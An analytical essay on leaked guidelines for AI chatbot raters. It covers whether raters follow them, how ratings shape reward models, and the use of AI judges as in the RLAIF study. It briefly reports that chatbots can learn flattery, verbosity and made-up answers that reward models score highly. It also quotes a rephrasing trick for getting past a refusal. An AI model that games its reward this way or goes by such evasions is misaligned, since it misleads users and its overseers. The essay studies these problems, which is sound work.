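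Having raters repeat a task won't reveal every problem. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will give the same scores as before, and a developer may mistake their different readings of the word for a difference in values. Raters could reveal such a misunderstanding in written summaries and critiques like Project Lily's, but not by clicking on the better of two pictures.

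## Whether raters follow the guidelines and whether ratings change the chatbot

People mostly read leaked guidelines to find out how a developer trains its chatbot. Cox, for instance, wrote that OpenAI's internal documents show contractors "training ChatGPT to not anthropomorphize itself". Getting from a document to a conclusion like that takes four premises:

1. The document was in force when raters did the work.
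2. The raters followed it.
3. The developer used their ratings to train the chatbot or to choose between versions of it.
4. The chatbot changed in the way the guideline intended.

A reader who considers each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident that all four are true. The chatbot may still behave as the guideline describes, because a developer can teach it the same rule in other ways, such as through its standing instructions. A rule can also have an effect if raters follow it most of the time but not always.

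### Whether the document was in force

A company's reply to a leak often helps to show whether raters were using the leaked guidelines. After Engadget reported the new skip rule for Gemini's raters, Google explained why the wording shouldn't affect accuracy, so the rule was probably in use. Meta confirmed that its content standards were authentic. Surge AI said its safety document was old and purely for research, so it is doubtful that anyone was using it to rate a commercial chatbot in 2025. Cox saw the Project Lily guide along with real prompts and Slack channels from the project, which is good evidence that people were using the guide.

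Even a guideline in force may have little effect on the ratings that a developer keeps. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early weeks for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. A guideline that leaked in the second week could therefore be genuine even if the developer kept almost none of the ratings made under it. Long-running projects, like GlobalLogic's work for Google, may not follow this pattern.

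### Changing rules and consensus meetings

GlobalLogic's raters faced rapidly changing guidelines as well as tight deadlines, according to Tangermann. Frequent changes can cancel out a rule's effect on the ratings even if raters usually follow it. If an old rule favours answer A, its replacement favours answer B, and raters follow the current rule 90% of the time, a batch with equal numbers of ratings from before and after the change will be split 50–50. A reward model trained on that batch would learn no preference between the two answers. A developer can discard the older ratings if it records which version of the guidelines each rater used. Without that record, it may mistake the effect of the change for ordinary disagreement between raters.

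One rater said that the more domineering colleague prevailed in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings. How much such meetings improve compliance with the guidelines depends on how they settle disagreements. In a hypothetical case, two raters independently choose between a pair of answers. One makes the choice the guidelines require 80% of the time, and the other does so 60% of the time. They agree on the right choice in 48% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 8%, and disagree in 44%. If they reread the guidelines and settle every disagreement correctly, 92% of the final ratings comply. If the more forceful rater wins regardless of who is right, and each is the more forceful half the time, 70% comply. If the less accurate rater always wins, 60% comply, the same as if that rater had worked alone.

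Casilli thought that cultural capital or motivation might decide which rater prevails when raters meet to settle their differences. Cultural capital has little to do with knowing the guidelines, though a motivated rater may be more likely to have read them. If a vendor kept the scores from before the meeting, it could check which raters changed theirs.

### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

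OpenAI's contractors are not supposed to use AI for their ratings. One document that Cox obtained, written for contractors who review other people's work, bans these reviewers from using AI themselves, even Grammarly or AI translation. It also bans AI detectors such as GPTZero because "They are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are told to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue."

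One contractor said using AI is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using large language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These accounts are good evidence that vendors enforce the ban and that many people break it, but they don't show how common violations are. One contractor said that when contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", the answer is usually yes, but people presumably post only examples that already look suspicious. Most signs of AI use also depend on written comments. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice, there are no repetitive phrases to notice, so reviewers would have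 to rely on the contractor's speed or pattern of choices.

A contractor who uses AI may still be following the scoring rules, since a chatbot with the guidelines in its prompt might apply them more consistently than a tired person. But OpenAI could run that chatbot itself for much less money, and Mercor says it hires people for their expertise and judgement. On Project Lily, raters look for flattery and AI-speak, and a chatbot that writes that way itself might not mark them as faults.

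Cox raises a broader worry about model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on AI-written text. IBTimes Australia points out that his report doesn't prove this has happened to OpenAI's models. The danger seems greater when contractors write example answers than when they score existing ones, because a score adds no new text for the chatbot to imitate.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia, the contractor doubts this makes much difference, since hundreds of others are also rating, but adds, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

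A few raters who disobey a guideline weaken its effect without reversing it. If honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, a reward model will score that answer about 1.4 points higher. If one rater in ten reverses every choice, the better answer still wins 74% of the time and scores about 1.0 point higher. The difference disappears only if such raters supply half the ratings. A habit that most raters share, such as hurrying, can do more damage than a few disobedient raters.

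### What Google means by "directly"

Google has twice given nearly the same answer to reports about its raters. In December 2024, it told Engadget that the raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. In September 2025, in the statement that Tangermann quotes, it said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Adding "models" makes it harder to read the statement as only about search algorithms. If the statement is accurate, Google doesn't feed these raters' scores directly into Gemini's training.

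Ratings that do not "directly" change a product can still influence it. Fortune (2017) reported that the findings of Google's search raters do not directly change search results, but that Google would use them to improve its search algorithms. One low rating doesn't lower a page's rank, but many low ratings can lead engineers to change how Google ranks every page. Similarly, Google may never train Gemini on a particular rating but may still use it to help decide which version to release.

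Using ratings to choose between versions can have a large effect. If the ratings of ten versions vary at random, following a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the guidelines told raters to reward warmth, Google would tend to release a warmer chatbot even if it never trained on the ratings.

Ratings could also influence Gemini through an automatic rater. In 2025 Wired reported on internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic's ratings were being used to train a system to rate answers automatically. Later reports differ on who was building it. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* says it was GlobalLogic, while Tom's Hardware says it was Google and adds that it wasn't clear whether the system was ready to replace people. If Google trained Gemini on that system's scores, people's ratings would affect Gemini indirectly, and Google's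 statement would still be literally true. But the documents, as these outlets describe them, don't show that Google did this. Google may have wanted the automatic rater only for measurement, which would fit its statement better.

The statement also covers only ratings. Some contractors rewrote answers or entered information, and Google could train on that text even if it never trained on a score. The workers can't settle the matter, since one GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian they had "no idea where it was going" or how Google used it.

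OpenAI's use of its ratings is a little clearer. Cox reports that Project Lily's review teams aim to improve ChatGPT's responses, and Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models. "Improve" could mean either training or testing. Lambert warns that developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model, so even ratings bought for training may have no effect.

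### How a guideline can become an AI judge's prompt

A developer can also give its guidelines straight to a model and let it do the rating. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how researchers at Google did this with PaLM 2, an earlier Google model:

1. The prompt opens with a preamble about the task. A short version essentially asks which answer is better, while a detailed version resembles the instructions that human raters usually get.
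2. The prompt may include a few worked examples. It then gives the text and two possible answers, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=".
3. The researchers look at how likely the model is to continue with "1" or "2". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the first answer gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75% of the preference.
4. They repeat the question with the answers in reverse order, because models can favour an answer for its position, and average the two results. If the same answer gets 55% the second time, its final figure is 65%.
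5. They train a reward model on these figures and use it to train another model, as they would with human ratings.

(The probabilities are invented.) The researchers also tried a shorter method without a separate reward model, in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. When both methods used judges of the same size, people preferred the shorter method's summaries 60% of the time.

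Training on the AI's judgments worked about as well as training on people's. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human ratings. In a direct comparison, the two trained models tied. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

If a developer has an AI judge rate responses using the guidelines written for human raters, it matters much less whether the human raters follow them. The AI judge doesn't get tired or give in to pressure from colleagues. A leaked copy of the guidelines would then be better evidence of how the developer trains its chatbot, though a mistake in them could affect millions of ratings.

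The wording of the instructions made surprisingly little difference in the Google experiment. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge agreed with human raters, without worked examples or a request to explain its reasoning:

| Task | Short preamble | Detailed preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.1% |

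Also asking the judge to explain its reasoning raised its agreement with human raters on summaries to 78.0%, the best result for that task. Human raters of similar summaries agree with each other about 73% to 77% of the time. That comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human rater had been highly confident.

PaLM 2 could apparently predict fairly well what people like in a summary without the detailed instructions. It could hardly have inferred a rule like GlobalLogic's, under which an answer may repeat a slur that the user typed but not introduce one. The wording of the instructions should matter much more for rules like that.

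The experiment is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that Google trained Gemini this way. Lambert says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Lee and colleagues also recommend treating trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Google's December 2024 instruction to Gemini's raters not to skip specialized questions fell far short of that standard.

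### Whether the chatbot learns what the guideline asked for

Lee and colleagues' results also support the fourth premise, because training on ratings moved the model in the intended direction. Before training on feedback, 64% of the model's answers in a test of harmless dialogue were harmless. Training on human ratings raised that to 76%, and training on the AI judge's ratings raised it to 88%.

Ratings can also teach the chatbot things that nobody wrote down. Both kinds of training tended to make the model's answers longer, which may have helped impress the evaluators, although the trained models still did better after the researchers corrected for length. Lambert writes that a model can pick up flattery, long-windedness and formatting habits from preference data, often because developers didn't think to mention them in the criteria for raters.

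Even an explicit rule may be only partly effective. OpenAI had told raters of its Reddit summaries to penalize claims that weren't in the original post. Lee and colleagues trained a model on ratings from that project, and one of its summaries said the post's author was 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The rule therefore didn't eliminate the fault, though one example isn't enough to tell how often it happened.

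Lambert suggests a reason in *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods. Developers want a good chatbot, but they train a reward model to predict which answer raters will choose. The reward model can predict most choices correctly and still give a high score to a plausible but made-up answer. When developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, it may learn to make up more answers like that.

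Outsiders can test whether a chatbot follows a leaked rule, but it is harder to find out why. If ChatGPT stopped telling grieving users "I know what that's like", the cause could be Project Lily, a line in its standing instructions or a change in its other training data. Arbitrary rules make better tests because a chatbot is less likely to follow them for some other reason. If a chatbot followed a dozen of Surge AI's odder rulings, that would be much stronger evidence of Surge's influence than if it declined to give instructions for making a gun.

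### What outsiders can't compare

In the lecture, Lambert describes an "unaudited gap" between what a developer says it wants, the data it collects and how its model behaves. People outside a lab and its vendors normally don't see the instructions that raters receive, so they can't compare those instructions with a published statement such as OpenAI's Model Spec or check whether the finished model reflects them.

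This makes failures hard to diagnose. If ChatGPT flatters a user despite the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions to raters may not have mentioned flattery, the raters may have ignored the instructions, or OpenAI may have given the raters' judgments too little weight in training. A clearer guide would solve only the first problem, and an outsider who has just the Model Spec can't tell which problem OpenAI has.

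OpenAI released the full instructions for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 but later deleted them, according to Lambert, who recovered them and posted a copy on his book's website.

### Whether companies should publish their guidelines

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, called for more transparency about reward models. They wrote that people often consider these models central to a chatbot's performance, yet very little information exists about what they can do or how developers train and test them. Publishing guidelines would help Willison more, because he values such documents as a guide to chatbots' behaviour. Lambert and colleagues would also need the reward models or the ratings.

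One argument for secrecy is that people could game the rules if they knew them. OpenAI's reviewers must not tell other contractors the warning signs of AI use because, according to their instructions, "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." Raters have to see the scoring rules anyway, but publishing them could help job applicants rehearse for a screening test. It could also help users find wording that gets past a refusal, such as asking how "people" break into offices, though anyone can discover that by rephrasing the question. A company could publish its general rules, as Google does for its search raters, and withhold the test questions and the most dangerous examples.

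Companies also compete over rating data. According to a passage from The Verge quoted by the forum user bartleby, only companies that can afford to buy such data can compete, and those that get it are "highly motivated to keep it secret". This is a journalist's description of the companies' motives, not their own, and it is about the data rather than the guidelines. A rival with only the guidelines would still have to pay thousands of raters, unless it put the text into an AI judge's prompt. AI judges therefore strengthen the commercial case for secrecy, but the small differences in Lee and colleagues' table suggest that a rival would often gain little from longer instructions.

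Surge AI has blamed its secrecy on its customers. Lambert, who has bought rating data, found that contracts often stop the buyer from releasing it, and that the default terms may do so in the fine print. Both accounts can be true, since a confidentiality clause may suit both the vendor and the developer. The two can also agree to drop the clause. When Lambert worked at Hugging Face, his team commissioned a dataset called No Robots in the same way as the big labs, and it is available on Hugging Face's site. Confidentiality matters most before a product's release, because instructions for rating a new feature reveal that it exists. A developer could address that concern by publishing the guidelines after the release.

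The text of the guidelines would show only what the rules were. To make it easier to check whether raters followed them and whether the ratings changed the chatbot, a developer would also have to publish when each version applied, how often raters agreed before discussing their scores, and whether it used the ratings for training or testing. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed much of this for InstructGPT.
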